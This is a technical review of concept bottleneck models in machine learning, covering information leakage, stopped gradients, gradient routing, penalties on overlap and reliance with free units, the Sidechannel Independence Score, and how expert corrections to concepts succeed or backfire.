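Both tasks have complete concept sets. When concepts are missing, hard models lose more accuracy than soft ones. Almudévar and colleagues found that the autoregressive model scored 68.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.8% for a plain CBM, and 24.2% on MPI3D, compared with 99.9%. To address this, Havasi and colleagues add free hard units, 20 for the hospital task and 100 for the birds. During training, the predictor receives the true concept labels and the free units' values, so the task error can adjust the free units but does not pass through the concept predictions. When they withheld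 some concepts, this hybrid was about as accurate as a soft joint model. At least in these two tasks, the model could learn concepts and free features together without the task error influencing the concept predictions.

Hard concepts do not stop all leakage. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) warns that extra information can reach the predictor through concepts that are irrelevant to the task. The random planes in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments are an extreme case, because even yes-or-no labels based on them helped to tell odd digits from even ones. Each hard concept can carry at most one bit, but a hundred together can carry a lot of information about an image.

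### True labels and stopped gradients

Independent training always gives the predictor the true concepts and joint training always gives it the predicted ones, but a designer can also mix the two. RandInt, used in concept embedding models, replaces each prediction with its true label a quarter of the time. When this happens, the value the predictor receives no longer depends on the encoder's estimate, so the task error cannot change that estimate. In the gradient example, the task error's +1.4 disappears and only the label's −0.1 remains. Averaged over many steps with the same error each time, the gradient would be 0.75 × 1.4 − 0.1, or +0.95, so occasional replacement weakens the task error's effect without reversing it. It also reduced accuracy only slightly on the birds.

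Espinosa Zarlenga, who argues that some leakage is harmless, instead has the model compute its answer a second time with all the concepts corrected, and adds a loss term that penalises errors in this second answer. As the weight on this term grows, training approaches independent training. The term pushes the predictor towards weights that work for true concepts, which leaves less task error to distort the predicted concepts, although that error can still reach the encoder. Adding the term to his Hybrid CBM with 500 free units reduced neither task accuracy nor concept accuracy. For a concept embedding model, the second calculation lengthened training by about 10%.

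The share of true labels can also change during training. Starting with true labels gives the predictor clean concepts to learn from, and introducing predictions later lets it adapt to the encoder's errors. The language model Steerling-8B also feeds in true labels on a schedule.

A stopped gradient blocks the task error completely. The stop operation leaves a number unchanged when the model computes its answer but treats it as a constant when the error travels back. In a hybrid model, this gives

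y = f(stop(g(x)), ψ(x)).

The task error can now change the predictor f and the free part ψ, but not the concept outputs. For a plain CBM, fully blocking the task gradient from the concepts amounts to sequential training. Compared with joint training, sequential training raised species error by 4.4 points in Koh and colleagues' experiments and lowered accuracy by 8.8 points in Havasi and colleagues', but did not affect the knee grades. A free part can recover some of the lost accuracy, as in PCBM-h.

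Stopping the gradient keeps the task from reshaping the concepts, but it does not remove information that the concept scores already contain. The model that told odd from even digits without any relevant concept was trained this way. If g and ψ share earlier layers, the task error can still change those layers through ψ, which also changes the concept outputs.

### Gradient routing

A stopped gradient applies to every training example. Gradient routing makes it depend on the example, so that chosen data can change only a chosen part of the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this with a mask m for each example. In the simplest version, the mask consists of zeros and ones, and a layer's output h becomes

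m ∘ h + (1 − m) ∘ stop(h).

The two terms add up to h, so the output does not change, but the error propagates back only through the entries where the mask is 1.

Cloud and colleagues first applied routing to an autoencoder that compresses each image of a handwritten digit into a code of 32 numbers. During training, images of 0 to 4 could change only the first half of the code, and images of 5 to 9 only the second half. A penalty on the size of the code encouraged the halves to specialise. To check the separation, they trained a new decoder on each half. The decoder for the second half reconstructed the digits 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. Dividing the data alone would not ensure this separation, because without routing, a code that has learned only one set of digits can reconstruct the other set fairly well.

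They then trained a language model with 303 million parameters. In 13 of its 20 layers, whenever the next word was "California", the error could reach only one of the numbers passed between layers. After training, adding a value to that number made the model write about California. The words most closely tied to the number also included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, although none of these had a mask. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once the labelled examples have created a useful feature in one place, related examples use it too, and the rest of the network is less likely to learn it separately.

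Absorption is useful when only a small part of the data has labels, but it also makes a unit's meaning broader than its name suggests. For example, a unit named "California" also responds to Oregon and Texas. Routing determines which part of the model learns from an example, but not what value a unit should take. Unlike concept labels, it therefore cannot give an expert a correct value to enter.

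It also reduces accuracy. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, routing words in stories about trees and forests to extra units that they later deleted. When only some of these stories had labels, this method removed knowledge of the topic better than leaving the labelled stories out of the training data. But the model became worse at predicting the remaining stories, in proportion to the amount of data they routed.

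In a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology to a small region of the network. Deleting the region raised the model's loss (its error in predicting the next word) by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general texts, so the rest of the network depended on it. After brief further training on general text and then on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology texts but only 0.03 higher on general texts. The virology knowledge was therefore partly separate, but the model needed the further training to work without the region.

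Two later methods change how routing works. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explains that blocking errors at a unit's output also alters the errors that reach earlier layers, while the weights that follow the unit can still learn from the data. Its method instead blocks updates to the weights themselves. It also sets the designated region to zero when the model processes other data, which trains the rest of the network to do without it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It uses two adapters, which are small sets of weights added to an existing model. When the system detects unintended behaviour in an example, it blocks the update to one adapter and doubles the update to the other to keep the overall pressure to learn the same.

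## Limiting overlap with the free part and reliance on it

Stopping or routing gradients controls which errors shape the concept units, but it does not limit what the free part learns or how much the predictor uses it. It therefore does not prevent overlap, where the free part repeats information that the concepts already hold, or reliance, where the answers depend on the free part. Reducing overlap often reduces reliance too, but a model can have either one without the other.

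Suppose a knee model has a free unit that duplicates the "bone spur" unit. If the predictor gives the duplicate a weight of zero, the overlap is complete, but the predictor doesn't rely on the free unit. Suppose instead that the free unit encodes a bone texture unrelated to any concept, and that the predictor bases every grade on it. Then there is no overlap, but a radiologist who reads the concepts learns nothing about how the model reached the grade.

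### Keeping the free part from repeating the concepts

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to reduce overlap. In all three, the predictor learns from the true concept labels and the task error cannot reach the concept units, which makes it easier to study the free part on its own.

The first method whitens the concept units and free units together, so that no two units correlate. Unlike concept whitening, it does not rotate the axes to fit the concepts. It can also stop the calculation after a few steps, which keeps training stable but leaves some correlation.

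The second method adds a penalty on the covariance between the two kinds of unit. If C holds the concept values for a batch of b images and R holds the free values, the penalty is

Σ (over i ≠ j) of [(CᵀR / b)ᵢⱼ]².

The sum as printed skips every entry where i = j, so free unit 1 could copy concept 1 without penalty. If the code follows the formula, this may partly explain the method's weak results.

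Like concept whitening, both of these methods remove only linear correlation. Suppose two independent concepts each hold half the time, and a free unit is on when exactly one of them holds. The unit is on half the time whether or not the first concept holds, and the same is true for the second. Its correlation with each concept is therefore zero, even though the two concepts together determine it completely.

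The third method penalises mutual information, which is zero only when the free units are independent of the concepts. Since nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, an extra network q learns to predict the free values r from the concepts c, and the penalty is

(average of log q(r|c) over matched pairs) − (average of log q(r|c) over mismatched pairs).

c and r come from the same image in a matched pair and from different images in a mismatched pair. If the concepts reveal nothing about the free units, q does equally well on both kinds of pair and the penalty is zero. The method can remove only the dependence that q detects.

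Zabounidis and colleagues tested each trained model in three ways. They replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, replaced them with the predictions for another, randomly chosen image, or replaced the free part with random values. The table gives accuracy for a plain CBM, a hybrid with no constraint on overlap, and hybrids with whitening or the mutual-information penalty.

| Data and model | Normal use | True concepts | Random concepts | Random free part |
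|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, plain CBM | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| CIFAR-100, no constraint | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, whitening | 60% | 68% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, mutual information | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |
| Birds, plain CBM | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Birds, no constraint | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Birds, whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Birds, mutual information | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |
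| Knees, plain CBM | 69% | 96% | 39% | – |
| Knees, no constraint | 72% | 78% | 67% | 46% |
| Knees, whitening | 71% | 90% | 38% | 56% |
| Knees, mutual information | 67% | 94% | 40% | 66% |

For CIFAR-100, the concepts were 20 broad categories with five classes each. Knowing the category still leaves five possible classes, so the concepts alone can give at most 20% accuracy. Without a constraint, the hybrid relied almost entirely on its free part. Replacing its predicted concepts with random ones lowered accuracy by only one point, but replacing them with the true ones raised it by 12 points. One possible reason is that true labels are exact zeros and ones, whereas the encoder's predictions are less certain and affect the answer less. A model can therefore improve when someone corrects its concepts, even if it hardly uses them otherwise.

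The mutual-information penalty made the model need both parts, without reducing its accuracy. With a random free part, the hybrid's accuracy was 11%, the same as the plain CBM's, and with random concepts it was 8%. However, making the free part independent of the concepts does not make it easier to interpret. For example, it could number the five classes within each category from 1 to 5, so that 3 would mean one thing for fish and another for flowers.

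On the bird data, whitening and the mutual-information penalty gave the same accuracy with true concepts, but with random concepts, accuracy was 60% for whitening and 19% for the penalty. The penalty still left some overlap. The bird concepts determine the species, so a free part independent of them would contain no information about the species. Randomising it should then barely reduce accuracy, but accuracy fell from 76% to 44%.

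On the knee data, the penalty left the model barely using the free part, since replacing that part's values with random ones lowered accuracy by only one point. The penalty also reduced normal accuracy from 72% to 67%, slightly below that of the plain CBM. A free part can compensate for the encoder's mistakes only by repeating some of the information the concepts should have contained, so removing the overlap also prevents it from compensating.

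The penalty is harmful when the labels are poor. When Zabounidis and colleagues repeated the bird experiment with the crowdworkers' original labels instead of the majority vote, supplying the "true" concepts lowered a plain CBM's accuracy from 47% to 37%. The penalty made the hybrid depend more on these noisy concepts, and its normal accuracy fell from 76% to 73%.

They also checked whether measured overlap predicts accuracy with true concepts. With eight free units on CIFAR-100, estimated mutual information explained 88% of the variation in this accuracy between models, while linear correlation explained 13%. On the bird dataset, linear correlation was the better predictor for free parts of up to eight units, so neither measure can replace testing the model directly.

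*Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to five datasets and introduces the term "concept-residual overlap". It reports that the mutual-information penalty restores reliance on the concepts without reducing accuracy. The 2023 results support this for CIFAR-100 but not for the bird and knee datasets, where the penalty lowered accuracy by three and five points, respectively.

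### Measuring reliance by switching off the free part

Reducing overlap does not limit how much the model uses information that no concept describes. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure that use directly. They write hybrid models in a common form, where c stands for the concepts and z for the free part:

p(y|x) = Σ (over c and z) of p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c, z).

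The image x determines both c and z, and the predictor computes the answer y from them. z is the set of free units in a Hybrid CBM, and the two vectors for each concept in a concept embedding model. In Sawada and Nakamura's model, z includes the weights θ(x).

Debot and Marra switch off the free part by replacing p(z|x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every image. Free units, for example, can be set to their average over the training data or to a default value that the model learns. The image can then affect the answer only through the concepts. The replacement also works for concept embedding models, because every image then gets the same pair of vectors for each concept.

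The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of answers that stay the same when the free part is off:

SIS = P(answer with the free part on = answer with it off).

The score has a simple relationship with accuracy. Switching off the free part cannot lower accuracy by more than the share of answers it changes, so

SIS ≤ 1 − (accuracy with the free part on − accuracy with it off).

A hybrid that uses the X-ray texture can diagnose all 100 patients correctly, but the concepts alone support at most 88 correct diagnoses. Its SIS therefore cannot exceed 88%, provided the concept units carry no more information than their labels. When the concepts are incomplete, recovering the missing information brings the score below 100%, but a score lower than the formula requires is harder to justify.

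A test set gives only an estimate of SIS. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error:

P(|estimate − SIS| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²),

where n is the number of test cases. They say that an estimate of 60% from 1,000 cases gives a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. That is too narrow. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043,

so the interval is about 55.7% to 64.3%. Getting within two points with this bound would take about 4,600 cases.

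A high SIS can also be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and a model detects all of them using only its free part. With the free part off, it answers "no" every time. The answers agree for 95% of patients, so SIS is 95%, although every diagnosis of the disease came from the free part. Subtracting the agreement expected by chance corrects this:

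(SIS − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here chance agreement is also 95%, so the corrected score is zero. Reporting SIS separately for each answer would reveal the same problem.

Debot and Marra account for imbalance in one of their two experiments. MNIST-Addition shows two handwritten digits and asks for their sum, with the digits as concepts. The model has a yes-or-no output for each possible sum from 0 to 18. Since 18 of the 19 correct outputs are "no", a model that always answered "no" would get about 95% of the outputs right. Debot and Marra therefore use "subset" versions of accuracy and SIS, where "subset" normally means that all the outputs for a case must match. They use the ordinary score for their other dataset, CelebA, so a comparison with chance would still be useful there.

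### Penalising reliance

SIS counts changed answers, so it does not vary smoothly and is unsuitable as a training objective. Debot and Marra instead penalise the difference between the predicted probabilities with the free part on and off. Training maximises

log p(y|c, x) + α · log p(c|x) − β · D(on, off),

where the first two terms are the usual task and concept objectives, D measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and β determines how strongly to discourage reliance. A higher β brings the model closer to a plain CBM.

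In their experiments, models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the free part. This happened even on MNIST-Addition, where the digits determine the sum and some of the models had neural predictors that could learn to add. Those models did not need a free part, but the ordinary objective did not penalize its use. With the penalty, they could achieve high accuracy while relying almost entirely on the concepts.

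On CelebA, the models predicted whether a face was labelled "male", "young" or "attractive" from other facial attributes, which do not fully determine these labels. The penalty had little effect on the accuracy of a model with a linear predictor, whose most accurate version scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without. For the label "young", many of the largest weights belonged to free units without the penalty, but with it the largest belonged to concepts such as "gray hair".

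The size of the weights is weak evidence of reliance, although the weights look easier to interpret. Multiplying a free unit's values by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves every answer unchanged but makes the unit look much less important. SIS avoids this problem because it compares answers.

If the concept units output graded scores and the task gradient can reach them, the penalty could also lead a model to move information from the free part into the concepts instead of removing it. SIS would rise, but the model would be no more readable. Debot and Marra guard against this by rounding each concept to 0 or 1 and blocking the task gradient, so their results do not show that the penalty would work as well with ordinary joint training.

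### When the concepts suffice but the formula does not

A predictor can still need the free part when the concept set is complete. Debot and Marra give the example of two yes-or-no concepts, c₁ and c₂, and a task whose answer is "yes" when exactly one of them holds. This function, called XOR, is the rule that linear predictors could not express on the Dot task. The table adds two free units that would help a linear predictor.

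| c₁ | c₂ | Answer | Free unit 1: c₁ and not c₂ | Free unit 2: c₂ and not c₁ | Sum of free units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The concepts determine the answer in every row. A linear predictor that receives only the concepts answers "yes" when w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b is above zero. The first row requires b to be negative, and the two middle rows require w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be positive. Adding these two positive sums gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is also above zero, so the predictor answers "yes" in the last row, where the correct answer is "no".

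The predictor can get every answer right by adding up the free units, without using the concept units. If the four rows are equally common, switching off the free part leaves at most 75% of the answers right, so SIS is at most 75%. The free part here supplies a calculation that the predictor cannot perform, but it adds no information about the task.

Debot and Marra use such cases to separate two kinds of interpretability. A model has readable inputs if its answers depend only on the concepts, and a readable formula if a person can follow how it combines its inputs. The linear predictor with free units has a readable formula but unreadable inputs. A neural network given only c₁ and c₂ could solve the task with readable inputs, but its formula would be hard to follow. The rule "exactly one of c₁ and c₂ holds" has both readable inputs and a readable formula, so the need to choose between the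 two comes from restricting the predictor to linear formulas.

The same restriction affected MNIST-Addition, where models with linear predictors were accurate only when they relied heavily on the free part. A low SIS can therefore mean that the concepts are incomplete or that the predictor is too simple. Training a flexible predictor on the true concepts can help distinguish these cases. If it does much better than a linear one, the designer should change the formula before adding free units.

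Reducing overlap would make matters worse in this example. Both free units are functions of the concepts, so a strict mutual-information penalty would rule them out and limit the linear predictor to 75%. A penalty on reliance would cause the same loss with a linear predictor but none with a more flexible one.

### Completeness, dropout and reliance

Havasi and colleagues proposed a completeness score for hybrid models, which concerns information instead of use. It is

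τ = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X),

the information that the concepts C provide about the answer Y, divided by the information that the concepts and the image X provide together. If half of the 100 patients have diagnosis A, the uncertainty about the diagnosis is one bit. The concepts leave 0.29 bits of it, so they provide 0.71 bits. If the X-ray texture removes the rest, τ is 0.71.

To estimate τ from a trained hybrid, one trains a second network to predict the free part from the concepts, then compares the hybrid's predictions using this substitute to its normal ones. Debot and Marra point out that τ can be high even when the model ignores its concept units. In the XOR example, the concepts determine both free units, so the substitute is perfect and τ is 1, but every answer comes from the free part. Unlike completeness, which shows whether the concepts could support the answers, SIS shows whether the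 model still gives those answers without the free part.

CREAM, the model with a graph of permitted links, uses dropout to limit reliance on the free part. At each training step, it switches off the whole free part with probability p. Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend a default p of about 0.8, so the predictor has to work without the free part in most training steps. Users can also switch off the free part after training without giving the predictor an unfamiliar input.

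They measure the result with Concept Channel Importance (CCI), which divides the credit for the model's predictions between the concepts and the free part. Let v be the reduction in loss when the predictor uses a given part instead of average inputs. The credit for the concepts is their average contribution when added first and when added second:

φ_c = ½[v(concepts) + v(both) − v(free part)].

CCI is φ_c divided by v(both). Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend keeping it above 0.5, so that the concepts contribute more than the free part.

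This is a lenient standard. On Fashion-MNIST with eight concepts, CREAM relied substantially on the free part and still had a CCI of 0.80, where a higher value indicates a smaller role for the free part. Its accuracy was 92.4%, although the true concepts alone support at most 60%. If the concept units hold no extra information, switching off the free part must change at least 32% of the answers, so SIS is at most 68%. Shuffling the free part between images lowered accuracy by 35 points, compared with 59 points for shuffling the concepts. On the birds, where the concepts are complete, CCI was 0.96 and shuffling the free part lowered accuracy by only about one point.

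More dropout generally raised CCI, and it mattered most when concepts were missing. When Kalampalikis and colleagues removed groups of bird concepts, accuracy barely changed even with 55% gone, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change in reliance that CCI showed. With dropout at p = 0.1, CCI fell below 0.5 once about 40% of the concepts were missing. With p = 0.8, it stayed above 0.5 even when only about 10% of the concepts were left.

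Debot and Marra compared their penalty with dropout on CelebA. Dropout could raise SIS only so far before accuracy would have started to fall, and the penalty raised it further. They also trained a concept predictor to work alone while a second predictor added a correction, but this improved SIS only slightly. Dropout and separate training both encourage the model to use its concepts well, but neither penalises it for changing its answer when the free part is available.

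### Two ways to do without free units

Distillation trains a readable model, the student, to imitate the predictions of a more accurate opaque one, the teacher. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) uses it to improve a CBM without adding free units. The teacher, used only during training, is a linear classifier that receives all the features of an image network. The student's predictor receives only concept scores and learns to match both the correct answers and the teacher's probabilities for every class. Those probabilities can show, for example, that a photograph of one dog breed also resembles another.

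On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, distillation raised the CBM's accuracy from 82.27% to 85.47%, closing about a third of the gap to the teacher's 91.30%. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, it raised accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44%, closing about an eighth of the gap to the teacher's 47.33%.

Distillation can help the predictor make better use of the concepts, but it cannot supply missing information about a new image. Unless the concept scores leak, the 30 patients with identical concept values would all still get the same diagnosis, even if the teacher could tell them apart.

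Tapli and colleagues found evidence of such leakage when they replaced the concepts for ImageNet-100 with random strings of letters. Accuracy fell by about 25 points but was still about 60%. Linear concept encoders leaked more, with more than 85% accuracy from random strings, because two linear layers in a row can reproduce an ordinary linear classifier. Tapli and colleagues' encoder includes a nonlinear step that prevents this, but they acknowledge that distilled models still need testing for leakage.

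Another approach uses several readable predictors instead of one. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, train up to five formulas, called experts, and a selector that assigns each image to them:

p(y, c|x) = p(c|x) · Σₘ p(m|x) · p(y|c, tₘ),

where tₘ is formula m. The formulas can be linear, or an automatic search can build them from mathematical operations that the user chooses. In a test with images of a pendulum, the search recovered the true formula for its horizontal position, 8 sin θ + 10, where the angle θ is the concept. Using several formulas also improved accuracy on bird and animal datasets from which the researchers had removed concepts.

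That improvement is possible because the selector takes the image as input. On Fashion-MNIST with eight concepts, "tops" and "shoes" each cover three classes, and four other concepts each identify a single class. Three formulas could therefore be enough to classify all ten classes correctly if the selector always chose the right one. A person could read every formula, but the choice between a T-shirt and a shirt would come from the selector. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the selector is a black box, and by Debot and Marra's definition it is a free part, though a narrow one, since a choice among five formulas carries at most 2.3 bits of information.

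Debot and Marra tested an earlier model of this kind, the Concept Memory Reasoner, whose selector picks one of several learned logic rules. On MNIST-Addition, it failed to learn rules that worked without the selector. When they supplied rules from a decision tree trained on the true digits and applied them all at once, the model reached near-perfect accuracy and an SIS close to 100%. This was possible because the digits determine the sum. With incomplete concepts, no set of rules could replace the information the selector takes from the image.

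## What happens when a person corrects a concept

A free part can make a correction backfire even when the expert is right. The following numbers are an illustration, not the result of an experiment. Suppose a model adds one concept unit to one free unit to get its answer. In a certain image the concept is present, so its true value is 1, and the correct answer is also 1. The encoder predicts only 0.2 for the concept, but the free unit has learned to supply the missing 0.8:

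0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0.

An expert looks at the image, notices that the concept is present, and changes 0.2 to 1. The free unit keeps its value, so the model now computes

1 + 0.8 = 1.8.

The expert replaced a wrong number with the right one, which made the model's correct answer wrong. Ordinary joint training doesn't prevent this, because its task loss depends only on answers computed from the model's own concept predictions, and with those predictions the sum was correct.

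This kind of compensation can raise accuracy, so training can lead free units to learn it. In several of the bird experiments, free units raised accuracy even though the concepts already described each species completely, most likely by making up for the encoder's mistakes. A correction can also have no effect. If the free unit duplicates the concept and the predictor gives the concept unit a weight near zero, the expert can enter any value without changing the answer.

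### Which models respond to corrections

Experiments on corrections rarely involve a real expert. Researchers choose concepts at random, replace the model's predictions for them with the dataset's labels, and measure how task accuracy changes as they correct more concepts. On CUB, they correct a group of mutually exclusive attributes at once, such as all the wing colours.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, who introduced the concept embedding model (CEM), found that jointly trained Hybrid CBMs were accurate before any corrections but gained little from them. Plain CBMs overtook them after several corrections. CEMs improved steeply with corrections, and on the face photographs, a CEM trained with random corrections (RandInt) did better than the plain CBMs even after most of the concepts had been corrected to match the labels.

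They also entered wrong values on purpose, since experts make mistakes too. Plain CBMs soon lost accuracy. CEMs tolerated a few errors before their accuracy declined, and Hybrid CBMs were hardly affected. The Hybrid CBMs' answers depend little on the concept units, which explains both their apparent robustness and their poor response to correct values. The researchers suggest that CEMs tolerate some errors because even the vector for the wrong value carries useful information about the image.

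How well a Hybrid CBM responds to corrections depends on the size of its free part and the completeness of its concept set. Espinosa Zarlenga later compared models on the version of CUB with only 22 concepts. A Hybrid CBM with a small free part responded about as well as an independently trained CBM, but one with 500 free units hardly responded at all. With all 112 concepts, the Hybrid CBM with 500 free units did respond, although less than the independent CBM. The Hybrid CBM in the 2022 experiments gained little even with all 112 concepts, perhaps because it had 1,680 free units.

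A CEM trained without RandInt also stopped responding to corrections when the concept set was incomplete. Much of CEM's advantage therefore seems to come from the corrections applied during training, and having two vectors for each concept is not enough by itself.

### Corrections on unfamiliar images

An expert's help should be most valuable when the image is poor, for example when an X-ray is noisy but a radiologist can still read it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study of what they call leakage poisoning. They trained models on clean photographs, added random black and white specks to the test photographs, and then corrected the concepts.

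With every concept corrected, a plain CBM was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because its predictor received the same zeros and ones in both cases. A CEM remained far less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. An expert who corrects a concept in a CEM chooses between two vectors, but the model computes both from the noisy image, so the predictor still receives inputs unlike those it learned from. A Hybrid CBM has the same problem, because its free units keep the values computed from the noisy image.

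Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each concept vector into a fixed part and a part that depends on the image:

eᵢ⁺ = ēᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(pᵢ)) · rᵢ⁺(x).

Here ēᵢ⁺ is the same for every image in which concept i is present, rᵢ⁺(x) comes from the image, and H(pᵢ) is the uncertainty, in bits, of the model's own prediction for the concept. The vector for "absent" has the same form. The model keeps 92% of the image-dependent part when it gives the concept a probability of 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. The design relies on the paper's observation that concept predictions become less certain on noisy images.

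Training also penalizes the predictor for wrong answers when it receives only the fixed vectors, selected by the true labels. This teaches the predictor to work from the concepts alone. During training, the model also randomly drops some of the image-dependent parts, and the finished model averages its answers over 50 such random drops.

On clean photographs, MixCEM was about as accurate as other hybrids. With 22 bird concepts, it identified 74.5% of the birds, compared with 74.4% for CEM, 72.1% for a Hybrid CBM and 56.5% for a plain CBM. Its largest gain on noisy images was on Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Using only 9 of the dataset's 85 concepts, MixCEM improved on CEM's accuracy after corrections by up to about 48%.

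On noisy images, MixCEM usually did at least as well as the best classifier that knows only the corrected values. No other model designed for incomplete concept sets did. MixCEM fell short of that classifier on CIFAR-10 and, for part of the curve, on the face photographs. The MixCEM paper attributes this to unreliable concept labels.

The gate helps much less without corrections. With 5% of the pixels corrupted, MixCEM then identified 29.7% of the birds and CEM 24.1%, a drop of more than 40 points for both. A network can also be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image, and then the gate stays open. A test with misleading backgrounds, which matched the species in the training photographs but not in the test photographs, gives some idea of this risk. MixCEM still did better than the other hybrids. But when the concept set was complete and nobody made corrections, the probabilistic CBM,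 an earlier model that also builds on concept vectors shared by all images, was more accurate on the test photographs.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that MixCEM cannot help with concepts that the noise also hides from the expert. Its concept predictions were also slightly worse than those of the best models on most tasks. On CUB with all 112 concepts, their ranking score was 88.0%, against 94.5% for the Hybrid CBM.

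### The case for harmless leakage

Most research on leakage treats it as a defect to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is a mistake when concepts are missing, because an accurate model has to get the missing information from somewhere. He calls leakage "benign" when it supplies that information without getting in the way of corrections, and he defines it by two conditions. Write R for the free part, Ĉᵢ for the unit that a person changes when correcting concept i, and a subscript −i for all the concepts except i. For a Hybrid CBM, the conditions are

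sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

localisation: I(Y; Ĉᵢ | R, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ).

Sufficiency means that the free part holds everything the image can add to the concepts. For the 100 patients whose concepts leave 0.29 bits of uncertainty, a free part that encodes the decisive X-ray texture is sufficient. Localisation means that a concept's contribution to the answer comes from its own unit. A free unit that copies "bone spur" violates localisation, because the "bone spur" unit then adds nothing that the free part doesn't already provide.

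These conditions concern the information that is available to the predictor, and a predictor can still ignore its concept units. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore relies on his extra loss for the answer with all concepts corrected:

L_int = average of L_task(f(c, ψ(x)), y).

He proves that minimising this loss maximises sufficiency. If L_task is cross-entropy and f can represent the true probabilities, the lowest loss that any predictor can reach is

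H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

Training cannot change H(Y|C), the uncertainty about Y that remains once the true concepts are known, so it can lower the loss only by putting more of the missing information into R. The proof assumes that a correction changes the concept units but not the free part. The experiments mostly use linear predictors, which may be too simple to represent the true probabilities.

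The effect on the opening example is easy to calculate. Let the free unit have the value z, and use squared error for both answers. If the encoder's prediction stays at 0.2, training minimises

(0.2 + z − 1)² + λ·(1 + z − 1)²,

which gives z = 0.8/(1 + λ). With λ = 5, z falls from 0.8 to 0.13. The corrected answer is then 1.13 instead of 1.8, but the uncorrected answer drops to 0.33. The model has given up accuracy without an expert to gain accuracy with one. In joint training the encoder can also change, and the large error in the uncorrected answer pushes its prediction up towards 1, which would remove the conflict. This may be why the loss did not reduce accuracy in his experiments.

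No term in the objective directly enforces localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it emerges because neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution that works. When training regularly supplies the true concepts, using them where they appear is simpler than encoding the same information again in the free units.

As evidence, he trained a network with no concept loss, but treated 22 of its internal units as concept units when computing L_int. Correcting these units improved the network's answers, and the units predicted their concepts with an average ranking score of 80.8%. The experiment supports his explanation, although the network still received the concept labels during training, because computing L_int involves setting the units to those labels.

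His main example is again the Hybrid CBM with 22 bird concepts and 500 free units. He compared it with an independently trained CBM, which has very little leakage. The last column shows how many of the five largest weights for each species a model shares, on average, with the independent CBM. In the first row, this number is for two independent CBMs that started from different random weights.

| Model | Task accuracy | Concept ranking score | Shared top-five weights |
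|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 47.61% | 93.90% | 4.45 |
| Hybrid CBM with L_int | 73.31% | 93.65% | 4.31 |
| Hybrid CBM without L_int | – | – | 2.01 |

The hybrid also improved as the person corrected more concepts, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the independent CBM with all its concepts corrected. At that point the independent CBM has the true values of all 22 concepts, so the hybrid's free part must supply information that those concepts lack.

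Missing information only partly explains the 26-point gap. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) gave a linear predictor the true values of 22 bird concepts selected by the same procedure, and it identified 84.9% of the birds. If the two sets are equally informative, the independent CBM reaches only 47.6% mainly because its encoder makes mistakes, and the free part probably gains much of its accuracy by compensating for them. The opening example shows how such compensation can make corrections harmful, so it matters whether L_int prevents the harm at every stage.

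### What the largest weights leave out

Espinosa Zarlenga uses the overlap in weights to argue that the hybrid classifies birds in much the same way as the independent CBM. He asks why people who call the independent CBM interpretable would not say the same of the hybrid. The overlap is good evidence for the narrower claim that, on average, at least 4.31 of the hybrid's five largest weights belong to concept units, even though 500 of its 522 units are free. Without L_int, far fewer of the five match the independent CBM's.

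But a ranking of single weights does not show how much 500 small weights contribute together. Suppose that the five largest weights are all 1 and each of the 500 free units has a weight of 0.1. If all the inputs vary equally and independently, the variance that a group of units adds to a species' score is the sum of its squared weights:

five concept units: 5 × 1² = 5, and 500 free units: 500 × 0.1² = 5.

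Together, the free units would affect the score as much as the five most important concepts, yet none of them would appear in the top five. If they tended to rise and fall together, their joint effect would be even larger. The comparison also depends on scale, because concept units lie between 0 and 1 while free units have no fixed range. A free unit with large values can have a large effect even if its weight is small. Repeating the comparison for longer lists, as he does in an appendix, doesn't solve either problem.

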